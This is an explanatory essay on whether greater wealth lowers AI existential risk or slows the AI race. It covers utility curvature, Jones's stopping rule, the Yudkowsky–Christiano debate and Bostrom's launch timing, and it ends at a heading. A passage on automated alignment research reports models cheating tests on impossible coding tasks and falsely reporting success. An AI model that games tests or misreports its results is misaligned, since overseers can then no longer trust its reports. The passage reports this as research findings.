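# Does Greater Wealth Reduce AI Risk or Slow the AI Race?

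## The question and the economic ideas behind it

Economists and researchers on artificial intelligence (AI) risk disagree about how wealth affects the dangers of AI. A standard economic argument is that people guard their lives more carefully as they grow richer, so growth should make a society more cautious with dangerous technology. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, puts the rise in US output per person since 1870 at about 18-fold. The claim examined here is that such growth has left AI risk and the race to build AI roughly where they would be in a poorer world with the same technology.

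Leopold Aschenbrenner, in an essay for the magazine Works in Progress, argues that economic growth increases safety because richer people will spend more to protect their lives. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance*, argued that growth brings the danger sooner, leaving less time to prepare for it. Others think wealth does not matter as long as rivals cannot coordinate, because a government that fears conquest will pay for dangerous technology however rich its citizens are.

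### Three questions inside one claim

The claim runs together three questions that can have different answers:

1. Do richer people want more safety?
2. Does that wish reach the people who decide how fast to build AI, and how carefully?
3. Does wealth also speed development up, by paying for chips, data centres and researchers?

Economists call a change in someone's choices that comes from being richer a wealth effect, as when a person gets a raise and buys a safer car. The first question is whether there is a wealth effect on safety. Even if there is, that would tell us very little about whether wealth reduces AI risk or slows the race. Voters might want caution but have no say over a private company's plans. Or they might get some caution while the same prosperity pays for twice as many chips. Those two strong effects would roughly cancel, and an observer who saw little change might wrongly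 conclude that wealth has no effect.

Comparing AI risk before and after a rise in wealth does not help much either. Wealth and AI capability rose together, so the danger could have grown even if greater wealth made people more careful. The useful comparison is between a richer and a poorer society facing the same technology, but nobody has such a pair to observe.

### AI risk and the AI race in late 2026

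AI risk in this debate mostly means existential risk. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) defines an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. Jones sees two ways AI could cause one, as Gilson (2026) reports for Stanford's business school. Someone could use AI to engineer a virus that kills everyone, or a superhuman system could wipe people out, perhaps without malice. An AI race is a competition in which developers accept more risk than they would alone because of the value of arriving first. Jones calls it a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice for itself leaves all of them worse off. Each laboratory reasons that the others will continue whatever it does, so it may as well continue too.

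*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the front of the AI race as a contest among three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI also build models, and China has dozens of developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and ByteDance. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the Chinese models might soon trail by as much as nine months.

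Governments race too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants developers to slow down, but only as much as the American lead over China allows. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

Many of those racing to build AI say they would like to go slower. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quoted Leo Gao of OpenAI's technical staff: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI endorsed a slowdown in September 2026. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were releasing new products as usual in the first week of October.

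### Whose wealth

Households and the state do not always get richer together. The standard argument concerns household wealth, since people with comfortable lives have more to lose and may vote or shop accordingly. A state's wealth is its capacity to tax and borrow. A rich state can afford to inspect AI companies and fund safety research, but it can also afford a military AI programme.

Wealth affects companies differently. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, values Anthropic and OpenAI at roughly $1.2 trillion each. The argument about comfortable lives applies at most to a company's owners and staff, because only people value extra consumption less as they get richer. More money lets the company itself spend more on safety, speed, or both. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), a working paper from the University of Chicago, models firms that divide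 their resources between safety and speed. In that model, richer firms always reach the goal sooner, but risk can rise or fall.

These kinds of wealth do not necessarily rise and fall together. A boom in AI shares can multiply a developer's resources in a year when the typical household's income hardly changes, and a general statement that "the world got richer" does not distinguish between the two.

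### Marginal utility and curvature

The standard argument starts from marginal utility, the extra well-being a person gets from a little more consumption. Marginal utility falls as consumption rises. An extra $1,000 may feed a poor family for months, but a rich family may not notice it.

The curvature of utility, written γ (gamma), measures how quickly marginal utility falls as consumption rises. In the usual formula, marginal utility at consumption c is 1 divided by c to the power γ. Suppose one person lives on $1,000 a year, another lives on $100,000, and both incomes double. With γ = 1, which economists call logarithmic utility, both people gain the same amount of well-being. With γ = 2, utility is a constant minus 1/c, so the poorer person gains 0.0005 (1/1,000 − 1/2,000), which is 100 times the richer person's gain of 0.000005 (1/100,000 − 1/200,000).

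| γ | Value of one extra dollar at $1,000, compared with $100,000 | Value of a doubling from $1,000, compared with one from $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 times | one tenth |
| 1 | 100 times | equal |
| 2 | 10,000 times | 100 times |
| 3 | 1,000,000 times | 10,000 times |

An extra dollar matters more to the poorer person in every row. A doubling of consumption matters more to the poorer person only when γ is above 1, so the common intuition that it does assumes a γ above 1. Utility then has an upper limit, whereas with γ at 1 or below it has none, and large enough riches can justify almost any gamble. Jones treats values of 1 and above as the relevant ones, in line with a large literature in macroeconomics.

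### What people will pay to stay alive

The value of a statistical life measures how much people will pay for safety. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, and each would pay $1,000 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million to avoid one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. US regulators generally use that figure, according to Gilson. At that value, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death, more than the annual US output per person of about $86,000. Jones (2025) uses the same arithmetic in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* to argue for large spending on AI safety.

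The effect of wealth depends less on the dollar value of a year of life than on the ratio of that value to yearly consumption per person. Jones takes a year of life in the United States to be worth about $250,000 and consumption per person to be about $40,000, a ratio of roughly 6. An average American would therefore give up about 6 percent of a year's consumption to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing that year.

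If consumption doubles, the ratio in Jones's formula rises from 6 to 6.7 when γ is 1, to 13 when γ is 2, and to 25.5 when γ is 3. With γ = 2, the same person would give up about 13 percent of a much larger income. This is because utility has a ceiling, and on these numbers the average American already has six-sevenths of the highest utility that consumption can provide. More consumption can add at most the remaining seventh, while death would take away the six-sevenths they already have. People in poor countries are further from the ceiling and, as Jones points out, should be more willing to gamble.

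Trammell and Aschenbrenner summarize this as "Safety is a luxury." In economics, a luxury is something people spend a larger share of their income on as they get richer. In an essay in Works in Progress, Aschenbrenner points out that Americans gave up far more to limit deaths from COVID-19 than from the 1918 influenza, which was arguably deadlier. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the country was at war in 1918 and had no vaccine to wait for. Aschenbrenner also calculates that doubling people's consumption might raise their concern about existential risk roughly as much as cutting their discount rate (the yearly rate at which they mark down future well-being) from 2 percent to 1.4 percent.

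### The hazard rate, and why growth differs from wealth

The hazard rate is the probability per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. Even a small rate adds up over time, so at 1 percent a year, the chance of a catastrophe within 40 years is about 33 percent. If the rate stayed at 1 percent forever, a catastrophe would eventually be certain.

The wealth effect depends on the level of wealth rather than its growth rate. Someone with a steady $80,000 has more to lose than someone whose $8,000 grows by 8 percent a year. Growth determines how soon a society reaches a given level of wealth.

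Suppose a dangerous stretch of development lasts until incomes have doubled, with a hazard rate of 1 percent a year. At 2 percent growth, the stretch lasts 35 years and carries a total risk of about 30 percent. At 4 percent growth, it lasts just under 18 years and the total risk falls to about 16 percent. Faster growth reduces the total here only because the yearly hazard stays the same. If doubling the growth rate also doubles the hazard to 2 percent a year, for example because safety research needs calendar time, the total risk returns to about 30 percent.

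Aschenbrenner and Yudkowsky disagree largely about which of these cases resembles AI. Using the December 2025 version of the growth model in *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that risk is typically lowest when growth is above zero. Part of the reason is that a planner, an imagined decision-maker who chooses for the whole society, will pay more for safety as the society grows richer.

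### Externalities

Real societies have no such planner. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the decision-maker, as when a factory's smoke dirties a neighbour's washing.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the cost to people outside an AI company could be. A developer can earn an extra $10 billion by releasing a system six months early, but doing so adds a 1-in-100,000 chance that everyone dies. If its 5,000 employees value their lives at $10 million each, the added risk costs them $500,000 in total. If the world's 8 billion people value theirs at an average of only $1 million, it costs them $80 billion. A planner would refuse because that exceeds the $10 billion gain, but the developer goes ahead because it counts only the cost to its own employees.

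Suppose everyone then grows rich enough to value life twice as highly. The employees' share of the cost rises to $1 million and the world's to $160 billion. The developer still goes ahead, because although the wealth effect works as predicted, the people it affects do not make the decision.

A government could make it for them. In the same example, the cost to 340 million Americans, at $10 million a life, is $34 billion, so the United States would have reason to forbid the early release even if it cared only about its own citizens. It might hesitate if it expected a rival state to release a similar system anyway. Aschenbrenner acknowledges in his essay that safety from existential catastrophe is a global public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they contributed to it, and that countries struggle to provide such goods.

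Defence against asteroids gives a rough idea of how large the shortfall can be. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, estimates that the United States spent about $3 billion to cut the ten-year chance of an asteroid wiping out its population by 12 in a million. That spending makes sense if an American life is worth about $0.75 million, a tenth of the $7.5 million benchmark that Jones suggests for such calculations. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and other countries spend next to nothing. Yet only 9 percent of American adults in a 2023 Pew survey thought that NASA should stay out of asteroid defence.

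Chevalier's figures are back-of-the-envelope guesses, and free-riding is only one of her explanations. People may also misjudge tiny probabilities, or may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of all the individual deaths. But asteroid defence should be easier than limiting AI, because no company profits from making an asteroid impact more likely. Chevalier warns that costly limits on AI in the United States could prompt other countries to push ahead, particularly those where the marginal utility of immediate economic gains is high.

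## Arguments that faster growth leaves less time for safety work

A society that wants more safety as it grows richer may still not get it in time. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued this in 2013 on the web forum LessWrong. He had grown up believing that economic growth was one of the main sources of human well-being, and he wished his argument were wrong.

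### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky compared two projects. One is to build what he called Friendly AI (FAI), which can improve itself and still keep the good goals its designers gave it. The other is to build an equally powerful AI without that assurance. He thought that the future depended mainly on which came first, and reasoned as follows:

1. Safe AI needs a mathematical theory of how a system can rewrite itself without changing its goals. Each insight builds on earlier ones, so extra people can't speed the work up much.
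2. Unsafe AI is easier to cobble together from pieces that many teams develop at the same time. It probably also gains more from raw computing power.
3. Faster growth gives both projects more researchers and more computers, but unsafe AI makes better use of them.
4. Faster growth therefore brings unsafe AI forward by more than it brings safe AI forward.

Yudkowsky accepted the objection that a richer world would also give more money to safety research, but pointed out that it would give more to the rest of the field too, and most of the field was working on unsafe AI. He asked whether a conscientious person should turn down chances to speed up the world economy, but he did not propose slowing it, which he thought would be risky and have little effect.

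To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose that at today's level of resources, a capable AI is 20 years away and a safe design is 18 years away. If both projects' resources then double, the capability project goes twice as fast because its work can be divided perfectly among its workers. The safety project's work is harder to divide, so its speed rises only with the square root of its resources, making it 41 percent faster.

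| Case | Capable AI | Safe design | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original resources | 20 years | 18 years | Safe design |
| Both double, and both go twice as fast | 10 years | 9 years | Safe design |
| Both double, but safety goes only 41 percent faster | 10 years | 12.7 years | Capable AI |
| Capability resources double, safety resources quadruple | 10 years | 9 years | Safe design |

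In the richer world, safety work can still finish after capability work, even if people there care more about safety than people in the poorer world. To finish within ten years, the safety project needs 3.24 times its original resources, while the capability project's resources have only doubled, so a modest shift of spending towards safety would not be enough.

### Does growth mean more workers or more work per person?

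Katja Grace, another AI safety researcher, replied to Yudkowsky that growth should make research less parallel. If the population stays the same, growth means each person gets more done rather than more people working at once. A researcher with better tools and fewer chores gets further into a problem before a successor has to start learning it from scratch. That should help work in which each step builds on the last.

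Yudkowsky doubted that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had joined the discussion, would accept this, but Christiano did. He wrote that growth leaves about the same number of people working at any one time, while each does a larger fraction of the whole project. Yudkowsky's conclusion would follow only if simultaneous work harmed slow, cumulative research several times more than spreading it over many people did.

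Grace's reply is good if growth is spread evenly across the economy, but weaker if the boom is in AI itself, because such a boom draws people into the field. Christiano expected growth to divert few people into AI work, whereas Yudkowsky expected a wealthier planet to have more AI researchers. Grace's reply also does not address computing power, since a richer economy can buy more chips however its researchers divide their work.

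Other commenters doubted that safety work was the more serial of the two. The commenter jimrandomh thought that progress in computer chips seemed more serial than safety research, and that extra money might do more for safety because chip research already had all the money it could use and safety research did not. Vaniver asked whether people tend to see their own work as more serial than it is, and other people's as easier to split up. That worry seems fair here, since the argument that safety research can't be hurried comes from a safety researcher.

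### Institutions, war and the size of the effect

Christiano's main objection was that the effect was tiny. He counted five claims that Yudkowsky needed:

- The future depends mostly on whether the first such AI is safe.
- That AI will come quite soon, and relevant work has already begun.
- Safety depends mainly on having a theory of stable goals.
- The main difficulty in finding that theory is that the steps must come one after another.
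- A 1 percent boost to one year's economic activity noticeably changes how parallel AI research is.

Christiano thought that none of these five claims had more than an even chance of being true, and that the chance of all five being true was less than 1 percent. Even if they were all true, he guessed, a year of 1 percent higher productivity would make the future about 0.002 percent worse. Adjusting for his doubts about the claims lowers that estimate to 0.00002 percent. He thought the benefit from a lower risk of war would be several orders of magnitude larger.

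Yudkowsky answered that anyone can make a claim look improbable by breaking it into enough steps, and that the same method would make a moon landing look improbable. He gave odds of at least 5 to 1 that the goals of a self-improving AI would determine the future, between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 on the claims about serial research, and at least 10 to 1 that growth affects AI work. Multiplying these probabilities gives the argument at least an even chance, more than 50 times what Christiano gave it. Much of the gap comes from a disagreement about how AI will develop. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind. In that case, wars and poverty would matter in the long run mainly by affecting how people build that AI. Christiano thought such a sudden takeoff unlikely.

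Christiano thought growth would help people make better decisions about AI. Better education and public debate might lead someone with a dangerous system to delay running it, or help researchers notice that one approach is safer than another. By contrast, he argued, people trying to win a war or prevent a social collapse have strong reasons to take the risk. Yudkowsky asked why faster growth would improve these decisions, since people would make them at the same level of science but after fewer years of thought. He suggested imagining that the world had reached its 2013 level of development in 2003, and asked whether safety research would be in a better position.

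Christiano answered that growth speeds up what people are trying to do more than what gets in their way. People don't age faster in a growing economy, so they get more education in a lifetime. Wars also don't become more frequent in proportion to growth, so fewer happen before any given technology arrives. This seems right about ageing but less certain about war, because military rivalry sometimes accompanies growth and sometimes occurs without it. The commenter Kawoomba gave the example of a cold war between the United States and China, which would slow the economy while speeding up research on technology with military uses.

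Kawoomba also noted that research is such a small part of the world economy that almost anything could outweigh the effect of growth on it. Yudkowsky agreed, and he was much more confident that an end to rapid gains in processor speed was good news than that a recession was. With these concessions, his argument gives a strong reason to worry about growth in computing and AI investment, but a much weaker one to worry about richer households.

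### When growth changes only the dates

Growth might also bring dangers and remedies forward equally. The commenter mwengler told Yudkowsky that if a slower economy does not change how people divide their work, it only delays whichever kind of AI comes first. Total risk would then stay the same, as it does when doubling the growth rate also doubles the yearly hazard.

Wei Dai, another participant, gave an example in which growth does not set back safety research but slower growth is still better. Suppose unsafe AI takes 1,000 units of work and safe AI takes 2,000, and each year the world does 10 units of unsafe work and 1 of safe work. Without growth, unsafe AI arrives after 100 years. If both kinds of work grow by 5 percent a year, it arrives after about 35. In either case, the safe project has done only 100 of its 2,000 units by then. But with growth, the world has about 65 fewer years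 in which something else might change the outcome. Dai doubted that growth would raise the yearly chance of such a change enough to make up for the lost years. By the end of the discussion in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, though, Dai was less certain that slower growth was better.

Yudkowsky thought the change would probably come from the movement of people worried about such risks, which was growing faster than the economy. The commenter owencb called this perhaps the strongest single argument against growth. But it depends on how much a richer economy speeds up the movement. If the movement sped up as much as the economy did, its members would get as much done before the deadline as they would have with slower economic growth.

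However, faster growth reduces the total risk from hazards whose yearly probability doesn't depend on growth. An asteroid is as likely to hit the Earth in a boom year as in a slump, so a society that develops quickly spends fewer years exposed before it can deflect one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect acceleration to lower total risk partly because society would spend less time at each level of technology.

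Growth is also not neutral when prosperity changes what people work on. Capability research can pay for itself quickly and attracts money even in a fairly poor society. Safety research is more of a luxury, and owencb expected a larger share of people to fund it or work on it as society grew richer. Safety resources could then quadruple while capability resources only double, as in the last row of the table. This is the wealth effect again, but here it must be large enough to offset any difference in how well the two projects use their money.

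### Can more money buy faster alignment research?

In 2013 very few people could do the work Yudkowsky had in mind, and money could not quickly produce more of them. By 2026, AI systems could do some alignment research, the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher, a stand-in for humans supervising an AI smarter than they are. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it reached its full potential.

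Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and scored 0.23. The nine agents scored 0.97 after five more days and a combined 800 hours of work. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. At that price, a laboratory that doubles its budget can double its agents' research hours in the same week.

Doubling the hours that agents work does not necessarily double their progress. When Anthropic did not give each agent a different starting point, they all settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still did almost three times as well as the humans. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics problems, scoring 0.94, but scored only 0.47 on coding. It produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. That was an early trial of a single idea, so it is weak evidence about what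 agents could achieve with more attempts.

A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), followed in August. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy, one at a time. Their best methods significantly reduced the faults, even in models up to 4.7 times as large as the one the agents had worked on. These methods could also beat the ideas of 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But the humans' ideas were one-shot, so this is a weak test of what people could do with time to experiment.

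These results are evidence against the claim that safety research can't be split up, at least for problems where researchers can score the answer. They are weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's original argument, which was about finding a theory of how an AI could keep its goals while rewriting itself. Success at reducing sycophancy in today's models does not show that a thousand agents could find such a theory sooner than ten.

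Yudkowsky's assumption about capability research has problems too. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that capability research also has steps that must wait for earlier ones. Some calculations in a training run depend on the previous result, so adding chips allows more runs at once but doesn't shorten any of them. Copies of one model also tend to share its biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Better tools for dividing and coordinating work can raise these limits, but if the tools improve too slowly, automating research might speed up AI progress once without making it accelerate indefinitely. Parallel work can therefore speed up both kinds of research only to a limit, and Yudkowsky's argument holds only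 if that limit is lower for safety research.

### Does AI speed up capability research more?

In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found mixed evidence on how much AI was speeding up AI research. By August, Anthropic was describing AI as beginning to build itself, and gave this as a reason to automate alignment research so that safety could keep pace. The same agents can do capabilities or safety research, so their effect on safety depends on which they help more.

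*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that safety research may be harder to accelerate than capabilities research because it is harder to measure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Capability researchers can train a model, test it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat, but alignment researchers can't safely put a dangerous AI in charge of something important to see whether it misbehaves. They have to run substitute tests and judge what the results imply about the real case, and people often make systematic errors in these judgements.

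More agents don't necessarily improve that judgement. Suppose ten safety tests each have a 10 percent chance of missing a dangerous model. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is one in 10 billion. If they all share the same flaw, the chance is still 10 percent. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written research to share flaws more often than human research does, because the agents have the same weights and training data. They also expect that training on human approval will mostly leave the mistakes human reviewers are least likely to catch. Developers have already seen some warning signs. When they gave models impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of samples.

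The difficulty of checking safety results supports Yudkowsky's conclusion better than the argument he gave in 2013. Safety research might split among many workers as easily as capability research and still fall behind, because its results are harder to check. A laboratory that doubles its spending on agents can use a benchmark to confirm that its next model is more capable. It can run twice as many safety experiments with the same money, but someone still has to decide whether the results justify releasing the model.

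## How much risk a richer planner would accept

Suppose one planner made that decision for everyone and knew exactly how dangerous the system was. How much danger should the planner accept, and does the answer change as society gets richer? *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024), the published version of Jones's 2023 working paper, gives a simple rule for when to stop.

### Jones's stopping rule

Jones imagines an AI that makes everyone's consumption grow at a rate g and carries a hazard rate of δ (delta) a year. The planner chooses how many years, T, to run it. After T years, the danger ends, and the survivors' consumption stays permanently at the level it has reached.

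If consumption starts at c₀, it is c₀e^(gT) after T years, and the chance that everyone is still alive is e^(−δT). The planner wants to make this product as large as possible:

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Here u is the utility of a year's consumption, and being dead counts as zero. Running the AI a little longer loses δ × u(c) through the added risk. It gains g × c × u′(c) through growth, where u′(c) is marginal utility. The loss equals the gain when

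u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, which Jones puts at about 6 for the United States. The planner runs the AI until that ratio rises to g/δ. Population size and the discount rate cancel because they multiply the gain and the loss equally.

Jones assumes growth of 10 percent a year and a hazard of 1 percent, so g/δ is 10. At the start, the expected loss from the risk is equivalent to 6 percent of a year's consumption and the gain from growth is 10 percent, so the planner goes ahead. The planner stops only when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

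How long that takes depends on γ. With logarithmic utility, the ratio rises by the natural logarithm of the factor by which consumption grows. For the ratio to go from 6 to 10, consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of catastrophe. With γ = 2, the ratio is 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today's, so it reaches 10 when c is 11/7, a rise of 57 percent. The planner stops after 4.5 years, at a risk of about 4 percent. With γ = 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, at a risk of about 2 percent.

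Jones told Stanford's business school that the one-in-three gamble surprised him (Gilson 2024, *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?*). But even the planner with logarithmic utility is very sensitive to the hazard. If the hazard is 2 percent a year instead of 1, g/δ is 5, below the starting ratio of 6, so the planner never turns the AI on.

Jones says he made up both hazard rates to illustrate the trade-off, so the 40 years and the 4.5 years are not forecasts. The starting ratio is rough too. In his 2025 paper, Jones puts American consumption per person at $56,000 instead of $40,000, which gives a ratio of about 4.5 if the value of life stays the same. A planner with γ = 2 would then run the AI for about seven years and accept a risk of about 7 percent. At a hazard of 2 percent, the same planner would run it for about ten months instead of not at all.

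### Why a richer planner stops sooner

The rule sets a level of consumption at which to stop, and that level doesn't depend on how rich society is at the start. With Jones's original numbers, it is about $2.2 million per person a year if γ is 1, $63,000 if γ is 2, and $51,000 if γ is 3. A richer society is closer to the stopping point or already past it. The table applies the rule to three societies that face the same AI, which brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent hazard.

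| Starting consumption per person | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 47 years, 37% risk | 11.5 years, 11% risk | 9 years, 9% risk |
| $40,000 | 40 years, 33% risk | 4.5 years, 4% risk | 2.4 years, 2% risk |
| $80,000 | 33 years, 28% risk | never starts | never starts |

Wealth alone can change how much risk a planner accepts, but the size of the effect depends almost entirely on γ. With γ = 2, doubling a society's consumption leads a planner who would have accepted the risk for a short time to refuse it altogether. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), the planner would still accept the risk for a very long time, but for seven years less than before.

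Curvature matters so much because utility has a ceiling only when γ is above 1. With γ = 2, today's utility is 6 and the ceiling is 7. The first doubling of consumption adds 0.5, the next 0.25 and the one after that 0.125, so soon no doubling is worth much risk. With logarithmic utility, every doubling adds 0.69 no matter how rich people already are, so people must be enormously wealthy before the planner has enough to lose to refuse the risk.

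The rule is less useful for very poor societies. With γ = 2 and Jones's numbers, utility falls to zero when consumption is about $5,700 a year, which implies that anyone living on less would be better off dead. Hundreds of millions of people live on less and plainly consider their lives worth living. Jones's suggestion that poor countries would be more willing to gamble may still be right, but we can't use this formula to estimate how much more willing.

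Stopping is also a crude way to be careful. In an earlier model, from 2016, Jones let scientists choose between work that makes people richer and work that keeps them alive. Matt Clancy explains in his newsletter New Things Under the Sun that researchers in that model move towards safety as society gets richer, and growth slows but doesn't have to end. Clancy doubts that this fits history. If wealth made people steadily safer, it would be odd that they gained the means to wipe themselves out only with nuclear weapons. The stopping rule can't settle this question because it holds the hazard fixed.

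Pausing could also make the AI safer, which the simple rule leaves out. Houlden (2024) extends the model in Jones's *The AI Dilemma* to include that possibility, along with growth that does not come from AI. After correcting an error in the code in 2025, Houlden found cases where the planner should pause before going ahead.

### If AI also lengthens lives

The argument so far assumes that AI offers only more consumption. Jones's second model adds longer lives, and here wealth has much less influence.

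In this version the planner decides once whether to adopt the AI, and everyone faces the whole risk at that moment. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows by 10 percent a year or immediately becomes infinite, a case Jones calls a singularity. The AI may also halve the death rate, so people live 200 years on average. The table shows the highest extinction risk the planner would accept.

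| γ | 10% growth, same death rate | Infinite consumption, same death rate | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

With γ = 2, infinite consumption is hardly better than 10 percent growth, because utility is already close to its ceiling. With γ at 1 or below, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite consumption. Jones finds this result unappealing, which is one reason to prefer a γ above 1.

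The ceiling does not limit the gains from longer lives. In the model, the planner discounts future well-being by 1 percent a year, and by a further 1 percent for the chance of dying, so a steady stream of good years is worth 1/0.02, or 50 such years. If the death rate halves, the stream is worth 1/0.015, or about 67. To halve the death rate, the planner could accept a 25 percent chance of losing everything and break even, since three-quarters of 67 is about 50. The result does not depend on how pleasant each year is, because the planner is trading years for years.

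Jones's formula does not quite support the conclusion that richer people would accept more risk to live longer. The next table applies the formula to societies at different levels of wealth, with γ = 2 and infinite consumption after a success.

| Starting consumption | Highest accepted risk, same death rate | Highest accepted risk, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Half of today's | 14.3% | 35.7% |
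| Today's | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| Twice today's | 3.6% | 27.7% |
| Four times today's | 1.8% | 26.3% |
| Without limit | 0% | 25% |

Richer planners still accept less risk in both columns. The risk they accept falls to zero in the first column but levels off at 25 percent in the second, because longer lives set a minimum on the risk that people will accept. Once a society is near that minimum, getting richer changes almost nothing. Accepted risk would rise with wealth only if wealth also changed something else, such as how patient people are.

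Patience has a very large effect on the accepted risk, and the direction depends on whether AI lowers the death rate. When Jones lowers the discount rate so that the planner cares much more about the distant future, the accepted risk with γ = 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if the death rate stays the same, but rises from 30.4 to 91.2 percent if AI halves it. Part of the rise occurs because Jones's planner adds up the well-being of everyone alive, and with an unchanged birth rate, fewer deaths mean a larger population.

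Trading years of life for years of life also assumes that extinction is no worse than the individual deaths it involves. Jones's planner considers a 10 percent chance that everyone dies exactly as bad as the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people feel otherwise, and anyone who does should accept less risk than his tables show.

### Bostrom's case for an early launch

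The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the argument from longer lives much further. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers when to launch an AI far more capable than people, counting only the interests of those alive today. They have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would cure ageing and hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. An immediate launch with a probability x of killing everyone raises life expectancy if

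(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true of any x below 97 percent.

The calculation does not include income directly. Wealth affects it through quality of life, because people who are already comfortable have less to gain from a better world than people who are poor. If life after the launch is longer but no better, the highest acceptable risk is 97.1 percent. If life is also ten times better, the limit is 99.7 percent. Wealth therefore makes little difference here, but it matters more when superintelligence adds fewer years of life. If it added only 20 years, the limits would be 33 and 93 percent.

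The 97 percent limit also depends on valuing a year of life centuries from now as much as a year of life now. At Bostrom's middle discount rate of 3 percent, the same comparison gives a limit of about 44 percent, a much bigger change than any difference in comfort makes.

Bostrom does not recommend launching at a 97 percent risk. In his more detailed models, the planner can wait while safety research lowers the risk of extinction, but about 2.5 percent of people die each year and miss the benefits. Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting removes about 2 percentage points of risk. The loss from ordinary deaths is about as large, because 2.5 percent of people lose an 80 percent chance of a very long life. The planner therefore waits only eight months. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show how the wait changes under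 other assumptions.

| Assumptions, each added to the one above | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life is twice as good after launch | none | 6.7 years |
| Extra years count for less in a longer life | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

The second and third rows give an idea of how wealth affects the wait. When the risk starts at 50 percent, people who expect no improvement in their quality of life would wait 11.3 years, while those who expect it to double would wait 6.7. Bostrom concludes that people who are poor, old or sick should generally want an earlier launch than those who are comfortable and secure. He adds that a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore move faster.

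The last row uses a curvature of 0.26 for years of life, a typical value in health economics. That is much lower than the 2 or 3 that Jones uses for consumption, so 1,400 years still look very attractive. People might value their thousandth year much less than this implies. Surveys of patients choosing between a few more and a few fewer years provide little evidence about this.

Wealth could also reduce the need to take risks with AI. If a rich society found treatments for ageing without superintelligence, its people would lose less by waiting. Bostrom gives the example of age-related decline falling by 90 percent within five years. A 50-year delay would then lead to as many deaths as a delay of less than ten years does today. Jones's extension also leaves out this possibility, since it credits the dangerous AI with all the medical progress. If safer, specialised systems could deliver much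 of that progress, the planner would have less reason to accept a 25 percent risk.

Bostrom's practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would move quickly until the system exists, then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully, because safety researchers learn fastest when they can study the system itself. He acknowledges that nobody controls the timing and that a badly run pause could do harm, so his results do not amount to a policy. They also leave out future generations, whose inclusion would make extinction a far greater loss. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, counts the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

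### How much a planner would spend on safety

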